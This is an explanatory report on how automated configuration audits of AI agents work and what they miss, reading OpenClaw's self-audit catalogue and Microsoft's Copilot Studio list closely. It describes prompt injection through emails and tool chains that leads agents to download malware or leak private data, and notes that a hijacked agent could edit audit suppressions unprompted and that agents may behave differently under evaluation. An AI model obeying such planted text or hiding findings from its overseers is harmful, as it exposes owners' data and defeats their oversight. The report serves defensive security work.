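# What automated configuration audits catch and miss in deployed AI agents

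## What a configuration audit is and what it would mean for one to track risk

In an automated configuration audit, a program checks an AI agent's settings for any that make the agent easier to misuse or more damaging when something goes wrong. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Its configuration consists of its permissions, credentials, network access, connected tools, choice of model, and rules on when a person must approve an action. Security teams have long audited servers and office computers this way, but the practice is new for agents. There is still little data on whether agents that fail these audits come to more harm than agents that pass.

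### A mail assistant and its settings

A small firm might install an AI assistant on an office computer to read incoming mail, draft replies, and run commands on the machine. An employee asks it, by chat message, to put last month's invoices into a spreadsheet. The model calls a mail-search tool, reads the results, runs a command that builds the spreadsheet, and reports that it has finished. Nobody wrote these steps in advance, so the firm controls the assistant largely through its settings, which fall into three groups.

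Permissions cover what the assistant may do: which mailboxes it can open, whether it can send mail or only draft it, which commands it can run without asking, and whose passwords it holds. The usual standard is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other cyber security agencies co-wrote, gives write access to any inbox as an example of a permission that is too broad for an email assistant. Installing an MCP server or a skill can also widen what the assistant can do. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task.

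Exposed interfaces are the control panels, gateways and tool servers that strangers can reach over a network, whether or not those interfaces require a password. The gateway is the service that passes messages between users, the model and the agent's tools. If the employee wants to message the assistant from a phone, the firm has to make the gateway reachable from outside the office, and a careless setting lets anyone reach it.

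Model settings specify which language model and version the assistant runs, and its standing instructions. An audit rule may flag an old or small model on the assumption that it is easier to fool.

Strangers can also reach the assistant through the inbox, which the firm cannot close without making the assistant useless. Even when the gateway is fully locked, they can use prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. The Australian guidance describes attackers putting such text into phishing emails so that an agent that monitors mail downloads malware.

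What matters is an agent's effective permission, meaning what it can really do once all these settings combine with credentials and software behaviour. This can differ a good deal from what one file declares. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of three coding agents, found that a handful of programmable interfaces could carry authority over hundreds of different outcomes. In the mail assistant's settings, the single line "May run commands" covers deleting the archive as well as building the spreadsheet. Software behaviour can also undercut a careful setting. In a walkthrough of Anthropic's Claude, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) records a case where the tester had set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but the logged request to the tool server indicated that the draft needed no approval.

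### What the audit does with them

A basic audit finds the configuration files, extracts the settings, and compares each one with a list of rules. Some audits use a language model for part of this, to judge whether a permission looks excessive for the agent's task. The audit reports each match between a setting and a rule as a finding, usually with a severity. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, the rule catalogue of a personal agent, rates a data folder as "critical" if every user of the computer can modify it and as "warn" if only a group of users can.

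Running an audit takes very little effort. The scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) needs one command to check a project's code and configuration files for broad permissions, unverified sources and exposed credentials. An audit is called a self-audit when operators run it on their own agent, often with a command that ships with the product, as in OpenClaw. Operators can usually also change what the audit reports. The *Agent Audit* scanner lets them turn off individual rules, or report only what has changed since an earlier baseline so that old warnings don't reappear. A clean report therefore means only that the scanner found nothing it was set to report.

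NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same procedure for ordinary computers in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. It calls the procedure system configuration review and prefers automated checks where they are feasible, because people who compare thousands of settings by hand get bored and make mistakes. *Agents as Software* (2026) classifies the agent version as a form of static analysis, which checks whatever exists before the agent runs. For agents, that includes prompts and tool descriptions as well as permissions.

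### Penetration tests, monitoring and behaviour tests

A penetration test is an attack by people the owner has hired. Testers would send the mail assistant crafted emails, try weak passwords on its gateway, and look for two minor faults that together allow a more serious attack. According to NIST, a penetration test exploits a vulnerability to prove that it exists, whereas a scanner only checks whether it might. But penetration tests are slow, costly and risky for the systems under attack, and NIST suggests that once a year may be enough. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) also points out that hands-on testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, testers who get in through the gateway don't need to notice the four other bad settings.

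Runtime monitoring tracks each tool call, permission change and unusual pattern while the agent works. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it because agents behave dynamically, which makes it hard to keep track of what they are doing and what they should be doing. An agent's situation can also change after installation. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on cached authorisations, and so reaches account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. An audit at installation would have missed this attack because it had not happened yet. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agent auditors, sorts methods by the record they can use. An audit has only the declared configuration before a run, a monitor has the steps so far, and a later investigation has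 the complete trace.

A behavioural test puts the model in a situation instead of examining its settings. Testers might fill a mock inbox with fifty messages, hide an instruction in one of them, and count how often the model obeys it. This measures how the model responds, which no settings file records. However, the results can shift with small changes of wording and reproduce real conditions only in part, as the Australian guidance warns. An agent may also act differently while it is being evaluated, whereas a setting stays the same when someone inspects it.

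### Counting right and wrong findings

Two numbers describe how well an audit's findings match the faults that are there. Precision is the share of findings that are real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that the audit finds. Suppose an audit goes through 200 settings, and an expert then examines all 200 with care (the numbers are invented):

| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
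| Audit reports a finding | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Audit reports nothing | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is 15 out of 30, or 0.50. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The common single score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an audit cannot make up for poor precision with perfect recall. An audit that flagged all 200 settings would have a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18.

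That protection weakens when faults are common. If 120 of the 200 settings were faulty, flagging everything would take no skill but would give a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that flags everything would score on the same cases. Zhao and colleagues use that rule as the floor of their benchmark for configuration audits.

Someone can measure precision by checking the 30 findings, but recall is harder to measure because they must also check the 170 settings on which the audit reported nothing.

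### Declared, given a meaning, exercised

The expert in the invented example knew which settings were faulty, but in practice what it means to call a setting faulty depends heavily on the kind of evidence behind the claim. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public code repositories that contain settings for AI coding agents and found a risky declaration in about 15% of the assembled setups. They separate three layers of evidence: that a declaration exists, that documented software gives it a particular meaning, and that an actual deployment exercises it.

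The declaration is the easy layer to audit because another program can check whether a given line of text is in the file.

Kapner and colleagues had to withdraw 62 findings because their own scanner misinterpreted a setting. The Unix program `find` searches for files, but with the option `-exec` it will also run any other command, so the scanner treated blanket approval for `find` as approval to run anything. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blanket approval of `find` does not cover `-exec` or the option that deletes files. A second program they had written to check the scanner missed the error because it relied on the same mistaken idea of what the setting did.

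The meaning of a setting also changes over time and between products. One Claude Code setting that bypasses permission prompts stopped working from project files after an update, so a line that had been a serious matter no longer had any effect. Support for the field that lists a skill's allowed tools "may vary between agent implementations", according to the published specification (quoted in Willison, 2025). In Claude Code, this field approves the listed tools in advance but does not restrict the agent to them, though its name can easily suggest that it does.

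Kapner and colleagues did not measure whether deployments actually use the setting. A dangerous permission may belong to a skill that nobody loads, or apply only inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with nothing worth stealing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example similar to the mail assistant. A firm's agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and its settings include an approval step. The configuration shows that the permission is too broad, but not whether a person approved every external email in March, because it holds no record of sent mail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise states that scans before deployment flag likely gaps, but that no finding proves a violation will occur.

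### Three tests of tracking risk

An audit could track risk in a weak sense or a strong one. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for the weak sense as evidence for the strong one. Three tests distinguish the two senses.

The correctness test checks whether the findings are right, as measured by precision and recall. It depends on the first two layers, namely that the setting is present and that it does what the rule assumes.

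A faulty setting meets the contribution test if a better setting would have led to less harm, with everything else held fixed. Harm includes what agents cause, such as a deleted archive, and what is done to them, such as a stolen password. A setting can contribute to harm even if it isn't how an attacker got in. In an example from the Australian guidance, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool inherits the agent's privileges. Tighter permissions would not have kept the attacker out, but they would have limited which contracts and payments the attacker could affect.

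An audit passes the prediction test if deployments with more findings suffer more harm. An insurer or buyer who has only the audit report needs an audit that passes this test. But an audit can pass for reasons unrelated to the settings, since a careless operator may leave many findings and also ignore security updates. Deployment size also confounds the comparison. Kapner and colleagues note that the larger repositories they studied had more chances to trigger at least one finding, and a larger deployment probably also has more to lose.

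An audit can pass the correctness test and fail the other two. Suppose an audit correctly reports that the mail assistant keeps its logs in a folder that every account on the computer can read. If the computer has only one account, and nobody can get at the folder over the network, fixing this prevents nothing. Now suppose that an audit with perfect precision and recall flags 400 of 1,000 such assistants, and that over the next year 12 of the flagged ones and 18 of the other 600 leak confidential mail. The rate is 3% in both groups, so the findings did not help predict which assistants would leak mail, perhaps because the leaks came through prompt injection in ordinary email, for which the audit had no rule.

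A bad setting can also pass the contribution test but fail the prediction test. It can do real damage where it occurs and still predict little if almost every deployment has it or if most harm has other causes. A firm deciding whether to change one setting needs to know whether that setting contributes to harm, so poor prediction doesn't justify leaving a gateway open.

The operators of the 600 unflagged assistants have a clean report but the same 3% risk as everyone else. If the report leads them to connect an assistant to the payroll system or stop reading its logs, they are acting on false assurance, which means that passing the audit gave them more confidence than the audit's reduction in risk justifies.

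## What the audit rules look for: the OpenClaw self-audit read closely

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, change files and send messages. Its self-audit, `openclaw security audit`, has a public catalogue of about 120 checks, each with a severity and a one-line reason. By OpenClaw's own account the list is not exhaustive, but it shows much of what a passed audit covers.

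OpenClaw's *Security* says that operators who keep the default settings are "in good shape", and that "one command tells you if you have drifted". But the defaults assume the kind of use described in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, where each gateway has one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority over tools, and OpenClaw does not try to protect hostile users of the same gateway from one another. The audit checks settings against this trust model. One check, `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic`, warns when the settings suggest that several people share an agent meant for one.

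### The rule families

A plain run reads the configuration and the file system without contacting the gateway or starting any plugins. Each finding has a severity of "info", "warn" or "critical" and an identifier whose prefix gives the finding's family.

The file rules check whether other accounts on the computer can read or change the agent's data. `fs.config.perms_world_readable` is rated critical because the configuration file can contain passwords and access tokens. `fs.synced_dir` warns if the data sits in a folder that iCloud, Dropbox or Google Drive copies to other devices. Permission rules are easy to get right because they can read the permissions directly from the operating system, but they matter mainly on shared computers or after an attacker has got in.

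The gateway rules cover who can connect. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, a setting called loopback. `gateway.bind_no_auth` reports a critical finding when the gateway listens on a network without requiring a password or token. Internet scans are meant to count such gateways. `gateway.password_too_short` warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters.

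OpenClaw can also run the agent's commands in a sandbox, usually a container made with Docker, a program that separates software from the rest of the computer. `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount` raises a critical finding if the container can reach system folders, stored credentials or Docker's control socket. Sandboxing is optional, and the checks in the catalogue flag a missing sandbox only in combination with something else.

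The command rule `tools.exec.allowlist_interpreter_without_strict_inline_eval` warns when an operator has approved an interpreter such as Python in advance without requiring fresh approval for inline code. The agent can then write any program on the command line and have Python run it, so approving that one command approves nearly everything.

Plugins run inside the gateway's process, and OpenClaw tells operators to treat them as trusted code. `plugins.extensions_no_allowlist` warns if plugins are present without an explicit list of permitted ones. `plugins.installs_unpinned_npm_specs` warns if an installation record does not specify an exact version, because a later install could bring in different code.

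Only one check in the catalogue concerns the choice of model. `models.small_params` flags models of up to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which includes almost anything that runs on an office computer. The finding is rated critical if the model also has unsafe access to tools, and "info" otherwise. The rule is based on the assumption that smaller models are easier to hijack, which takes experiments to establish.

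The configuration doesn't record a model's size, so the audit estimates it from the name. A copy of the function in OpenSkyNet's *model-param-b.ts* searches for a number followed by "b", as in "8b", and takes the largest it finds. If there is no such number, the function returns no size and the check flags nothing, so a small commercial model with a brand name passes. A model with "8x7b" in its name also passes, because the pattern doesn't match that form. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* also listed a "model hygiene" check that warned about outdated models, but the December description of the audit doesn't include it.

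### Full command execution as a chosen default

The setting `security="full"` lets the agent run any command on the host computer, without asking first if approval prompts are off. This is OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator. The audit rule `tools.exec.security_full_configured` reports it as "warn" or "critical", but OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* describes the finding on its own as a broad warning and "not proof of a bug", and the trust model describes the setting as intended behaviour.

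The developers have considered a stricter default. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional mode in which approved commands run at once and a model reviews the rest. The model can allow a single low-risk command, and anything doubtful goes to a person. The default stays unchanged so that operators keep the choice. In an April 2026 post on the OpenClaw blog, the founder wrote that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is "safe by default". That is hard to reconcile with telling operators who keep the defaults that they are in "good shape", unless the phrase applies only to a single careful owner.

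An audit that looks for drift from a permissive default can miss the risk in the default itself. In the December catalogue, the check fires when full execution is enabled "by explicit mode/security" or when someone has turned off approval prompts. An operator who never touched the setting therefore seems to get no warning, although the agent has the same freedom. Deleting the explicit setting might then clear the finding without changing what the agent can do.

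The finding can also overstate the danger. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands run without prompts only if both the main configuration and a separate approvals file on the host permit it. If the configuration is permissive, a stricter host file may still prevent commands from running without prompts.

Outsiders who don't share the project's assumptions report many more faults. *Auditable Agents* says the *Agent Audit* scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, then automatically classed 90.4% as likely false positives, mostly because plugins are meant to have wide privileges. Similarly, maintainers closed 746 of the 1,309 security reports people submitted between 10 January and 30 April 2026 as invalid. The founder gives "the agent runs commands" as a typical complaint.

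"Invalid" here means that the software did what its designers intended. OpenClaw also takes no action on reports that show only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. This is reasonable for sorting bug reports, but an owner whose assistant obeyed a malicious email suffers the same loss whether or not it bypassed one of these controls. The precision of an audit like this therefore depends on whether one uses the designers' definition of a fault or the owner's.

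### Open access combined with powerful tools

The most useful rules check two settings together. An open group chat does little harm if the agent can only talk, and an agent that runs commands is tolerable if only its owner can message it. But if an agent in an open group chat can run commands, any member of the group can send a request that becomes a command on the owner's computer.

`security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` fires when open messages or groups can reach command or file tools that have no sandbox or folder restriction. A related check, `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec`, rises from "warn" to "critical" if any reachable agent has full command execution. These rules come much closer to measuring effective permissions than a rule that checks one configuration line at a time. They also fit the developers' description of most failures as "someone messaged the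 bot and the bot did what they asked". OpenClaw lists open access with tools as the first thing to fix, ahead of exposure to the public internet.

However, these rules cover only outsiders who can message the agent in a chat, not those whose emails or web pages it reads. None of the listed checks flags an agent simply for having command tools and reading strangers' mail. For example, the combination rules would not flag the mail assistant from the previous section if it had a closed chat, unrestricted commands and a public email address.

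An outside analysis, *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), points to the same gap. It pairs the threats at each layer of the software with their defences. The self-audit is listed as one of the defences against readable files, exposed gateways and open message policies. For tool misuse through prompt injection, which Huang rates critical, the defences are logging, tool restrictions and approvals. Huang also found no detection of unusual behaviour while the agent runs.

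### Protections that are written down but inactive

Drift rules flag settings that appear to protect the agent but have no effect. The clearest example is `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`, which applies when an operator writes Docker settings, perhaps to cut the container off from the network, but leaves sandbox mode off. Anyone skimming the file would think the agent was sandboxed, but its commands run directly on the computer.

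Other drift rules catch settings that don't do what the operator expects. For example, an operator might try to forbid file deletion by adding `rm *` to the list of denied commands for paired devices. The entry blocks nothing, because the list matches only exact OpenClaw command names, such as `system.run`, and not the text inside the commands. `gateway.nodes.deny_commands_ineffective` reports such entries. Similarly, `tools.exec.fs_tools_disabled_but_exec_enabled` warns when an operator has denied the agent its file-editing tools but left it a command line, which the agent can still use to edit files.

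When the sandbox is off, OpenClaw's behavior depends on where it is set to run commands. If the operator has explicitly chosen the sandbox, OpenClaw refuses to run them, a safe failure that the operator soon notices. If the setting is on its default, `auto`, OpenClaw runs them on the gateway's computer, and everything seems to work.

These rules are valuable because they directly address false assurance, where the operator believes in a protection that doesn't exist. But the file is their only evidence of what the operator intended. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's policies apply at several levels (global, agent, session and tool), with complicated precedence rules. If an operator misunderstands those precedence rules and writes a consistent policy that permits too much, the audit can miss the error, because only the operator knows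 that the policy was supposed to be stricter.

### What `--deep`, `--fix` and suppressions change

With the `--deep` option, the audit also tries to contact the running gateway, loads any checks that plugins supply, and scans plugin and skill code for dangerous patterns. Contacting the gateway helps because files may not show what is running. For example, the plain audit's `runtime.node_security_patch` check looks at the version of Node.js (the software OpenClaw runs on) that is running the audit command, but the gateway may be running on a different copy.

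If the gateway doesn't answer, the operator gets a `gateway.probe_failed` warning. Huang lists a failed probe as a separate threat, since an operator could mistake an untested gateway for a secure one, but rates it low. The audit records failed attempts and reports them with the error. In June 2026 OpenClaw could rate this finding "critical", but by December it always rated it "warn".

The code scan checks up to 500 source files per plugin or skill, skips files larger than 1 MiB, and stops after 100,000 directory entries. A `scan_truncated` warning means only that some files went unchecked. According to the July security page, OpenClaw does not itself block dangerous code when someone installs a plugin. An operator who runs only the plain audit and has not set up an installation policy therefore gets no code scan from OpenClaw at any stage.

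The catalogue marks 15 checks as automatically fixable with `--fix`, all of them for file permissions. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* lists one more repair, which restricts open groups to a list of approved senders. `--fix` does not replace passwords, disable tools, remove plugins, or change how the gateway is exposed. This caution makes sense because an automatic change to network access could lock out the owner, but it leaves most of the serious decisions to the operator.

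Operators can also suppress findings they have decided to accept. A suppression names an exact check and can be limited to some of that check's findings. Suppressed findings disappear from the main report but remain in the machine-readable output, and an "info" finding that nobody can suppress shows that the report has been filtered. This is a sensible safeguard for honest operators, but it is weaker against a hijacked agent, because shell commands that edit the suppressions need no more approval than any other command. The default is full execution without prompts, so these edits need no approval unless the operator changes that setting.

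### One configuration, before and after

Suppose the small firm sets up its mail assistant in OpenClaw with no extra plugins and a configuration file that every account on the computer can read. This invented example leaves out the mail connection.

```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "lan",
    auth: { mode: "password", password: "invoices-2026" },
  },
  channels: {
    whatsapp: { dmPolicy: "pairing", groupPolicy: "open" },
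  },
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      model: { primary: "local/office-8b" },
      sandbox: { mode: "off", docker: { network: "none" } },
    },
  },
  tools: {
    deny: ["automations", "gateway", "plugins"],
    elevated: { enabled: false },
    exec: { security: "full", ask: "off" },
  },
}
```

The gateway listens on the office network with a short password. Strangers who message the assistant privately must wait for the owner's approval (`pairing`), but anyone in a WhatsApp group with it can give it work. The firm has already disabled a few powerful tools. On the documented rules, the audit should report at least these eleven findings:

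| Finding | Severity | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fs.config.perms_world_readable` | critical | Every account can read the file | `--fix` |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | critical | Open group, command tools, no sandbox | `--fix` |
| `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | critical | Open group, full command execution | `--fix` |
| `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | warn | Open group suggests several users | `--fix` |
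| `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required` | critical | Control panel on the network with no list of permitted web origins | Set `bind` to `loopback` |
| `gateway.auth_no_rate_limit` | warn | Unlimited password guesses from the network | Set `bind` to `loopback` |
| `gateway.password_too_short` | warn | 13 characters | Choose a long random password |
| `config.secrets.gateway_password_in_config` | warn | Password written in the file | Refer to an environment variable |
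| `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` | warn | Docker settings present, sandbox off | Set the sandbox `mode` to `all` |
| `tools.exec.security_full_configured` | warn or critical | Any command runs without approval | Require an approved list and prompts |
| `models.small_params` | critical | "8b" in the name, no sandbox, web tools on | Switch to a large model |

The eleven findings come from eight causes. The word "open" contributes to three findings, and moving the gateway to loopback clears two. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how much is wrong, which matters to anyone trying to predict harm from audit totals.

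Running `--fix` should clear the first four rows, including the most dangerous combination. The operator has to fix the other seven. The firm can move the gateway to loopback without losing WhatsApp, since OpenClaw's hardened baseline uses both. Renaming the local model to "office-assistant" would clear the last finding by removing the "8b" from the name, but the same model would still be running.

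If the firm makes the repairs honestly, it is safer. Before the repairs, any member of an open group could have made the assistant run a command on the office computer. Now only approved people can give it work, its commands need approval and run in a container without network access, and nobody else on the office network can reach the gateway. A clean report means that, when the audit ran, these settings had acceptable values under its version of the rules.

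The version matters because the catalogue changes. The June list includes a check for logs that expose sensitive values, `logging.redact_off`, which the December list omits. The December list adds `gateway.password_too_short`, so the firm's 13-character password might have passed six months earlier. Neither list is complete, so a check missing from a list may still have been in the software.

The repaired assistant still reads mail from strangers. By default, OpenClaw agents with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and through other chat services. A supplier's email could contain a hidden instruction to post last month's invoices in a different chat, and none of the listed checks would flag the settings that allow this.

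### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations in agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making business agents with little or no programming. Most come with search queries that a security team can run across all of an organisation's agents. The people auditing these agents usually didn't build them, whereas OpenClaw's operators check their own agents.

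| Microsoft's misconfiguration | Nearest check in OpenClaw's catalogue |
|---|---|
| Shared with the whole organisation or broad groups | `channels.<provider>.dm.open` and the open-group rules |
| No authentication required | `gateway.bind_no_auth` |
| Risky web requests, such as unencrypted ones | None for the agent's own requests |
| Email to outside addresses or to recipients the model chooses | None |
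| Dormant agents, actions or connections | None |
| Agent acts with its maker's credentials | None directly; shared authority is part of the trust model |
| Credentials written into the agent | `config.secrets.*`, for gateway and webhook secrets |
| MCP tools configured | `tools.exec.agent_skill_mcp_boundary_drift`, in part |
| Model plans its own steps without instructions | None |
| Owner has left the organisation | None |

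Only three of the ten items on Microsoft's list have a close counterpart in the OpenClaw audit, and Microsoft's list doesn't cover file permissions, sandboxes, command lines or model size. Much of the difference comes from the products. Copilot Studio agents run on Microsoft's service, so customers have no file permissions to get wrong, and a personal assistant like OpenClaw is unlikely to be left running after its owner leaves a job.

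OpenClaw's lack of an email rule is harder to justify. Microsoft describes how an injected instruction could make an agent send internal data to an outside address, and provides queries to find agents whose settings allow this. OpenClaw agents can also message people outside the conversation, but OpenClaw's audit catalogue has no comparable check. Microsoft's queries could well flag the mail assistant that got a clean OpenClaw report.

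Neither list comes with evidence that its rules identify the agents that come to harm. Microsoft reports seeing these misconfigurations repeatedly in real organisations, but gives no counts and doesn't link any of them to a particular loss. Some of its queries are closer to an inventory than a test for faults. For example, the MCP query returns agents with an MCP tool configured, whether or not the tool is dangerous.

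Microsoft's example is a help desk agent. An employee connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool and turns off authentication, reasoning that only colleagues will use it. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten risks in this simple agent. Microsoft's first advice to security teams is still to ask the owner whether the behaviour is intentional before changing anything.

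## What settings alone cannot show

OpenClaw could close some of its audit's gaps, such as the missing check on outside email, by adding a rule. Adding rules would not close others, because the relevant facts are outside the settings or don't exist until the agent runs. One such fact is the agent's purpose, and Microsoft advises asking the owner whether a behaviour is intentional. The arguments for such a limit vary considerably in strength, and most have at least a partial rebuttal.

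### The file rarely states the task

Least privilege means granting only the privileges "necessary to complete the job", in Saltzer and Schroeder's classic wording, quoted in *SkillScope* (2026). An audit can read an agent's privileges, but a settings file rarely describes the job, so the audit usually can't determine which privileges are necessary.

*SkillScope* points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. Under the same setting, the mail assistant should send a file to an outside address when an employee asks it to invoice a customer, but not when she asks it to add up last month's invoices. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that new subgoals also appear while an agent works, so permissions broad enough for every task it supports will often be too broad for its current task.

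The same paper cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. A strict rule against unneeded permissions would therefore flag almost everything and couldn't pick out the dangerous cases.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which someone has to define least privilege: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data returns to the model, and what authority a sub-agent receives. Settings usually cover the tool list and sometimes restrict arguments or sub-agents. But nobody can determine whether a step needs a tool until the agent reaches that step.

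One option is to give the auditor the task as well as the settings. People type their requests to agents, so a program can read each request and work out which permissions it needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tried this on 600 invented requests at a fictional company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the minimum it needed from a list of 15 permissions. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the originals (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement), which suggests that the permissions a task needs are fairly clear to someone who knows the task.

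Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 by how dangerous it was. Compared with granting everything, limits set by department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a classifier that read the request raised this to 84.4%. The gap is a rough measure of what an auditor misses by knowing an agent's role but not its task. However, 21% of the test requests lost at least one permission they needed, and removing those permissions counted toward the 84.4%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a rate of 10% or more was too high for real use. The classifier would also grant too much if an attacker had tampered with the request.

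*PRISM* (2026) tests which tools a task needs by removing tools and observing whether the agent can still finish. Both methods answer the objection by adding information that the settings file lacked, so the argument that settings alone are not enough still holds. An operator could get part of the benefit with little effort by writing down what the agent is for.

### Authority from outside the file

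A settings file often names a credential without specifying what it gives access to. The mail assistant's configuration might list a database connector and an access token, but only the database's records show whether that token can read one table or delete them all. Microsoft (2026) describes an invoice agent whose database queries inherit the permissions of whichever analyst is using it. With the same settings file, the agent therefore has different access when a new clerk uses it than when the finance director does.

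A program can also get its authority from two places at once. Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

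An auditor would have struggled to find a wrong setting. The compiler needed its licence, customers needed to choose their output files, and the code had been correct until the engineers added the licence. But the compiler could not specify whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks.

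An agent's settings show what it can access but not whose instructions it will follow. The agent acts for its owner and, in effect, for anyone whose text it reads. For example, a supplier who can't open a firm's invoices can email the firm's mail assistant, which can. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies Hardy's confused deputy analysis to agents. It treats every visible tool as standing authority and argues for granting risky tools only when an authorised task calls for them.

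Even if an auditor collects all the outside permissions, no method can compute, for every permission system, every right the agent could ever obtain. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying rows and columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. The "safety" question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

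The proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. A chain of rows, each owning the next, represents the tape. Special rights mark the symbol on each square and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one step of the machine. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide safety for every permission system.

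Safety becomes decidable under some restrictions. Harrison and colleagues gave two. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, describes a third case, a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year.

| Permission system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Any system | No |
| Each command performs a single basic operation | Yes, but probably slowly in the worst case (NP-complete) |
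| No command creates users, programs or objects | Yes, but again probably slowly (PSPACE-complete) |
| Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper. The main theorem and the single-operation result still hold after their corrections. They also proved that the question remains undecidable when narrowed to one user and one file.

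Harrison and colleagues stressed that this theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe. An agent with fixed tools and no power to grant permissions presents a much simpler problem than the general one. The theorem bears more on agents that can install plugins, start sub-agents or issue credentials, because those actions add rows and columns to the table. The safety question also makes sense only after the analyst removes the users and programs they trust not to pass rights on. An auditor has to decide whether the agent belongs in that trusted group, and an agent that may follow instructions in strangers' emails doesn't belong there.

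Most operators only need to know what the agent can do today. An audit can determine much of this by querying each connected system for what the agent's credentials allow, if the operator permits it.

### Harmless parts that combine badly

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. His premise is that models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably tell who wrote them. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent gather the private data and send it out. A single mail tool can provide all three abilities.

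More often the three abilities come from different places, and an audit that approves tools one at a time will miss the combination. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 370 servers with at least one of the three abilities but only two with all three. They then assembled ten chains of popular tools, nine of them across separate servers, and attacked each chain ten times with a planted instruction. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, explains that such theft is hard to notice because each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals it.

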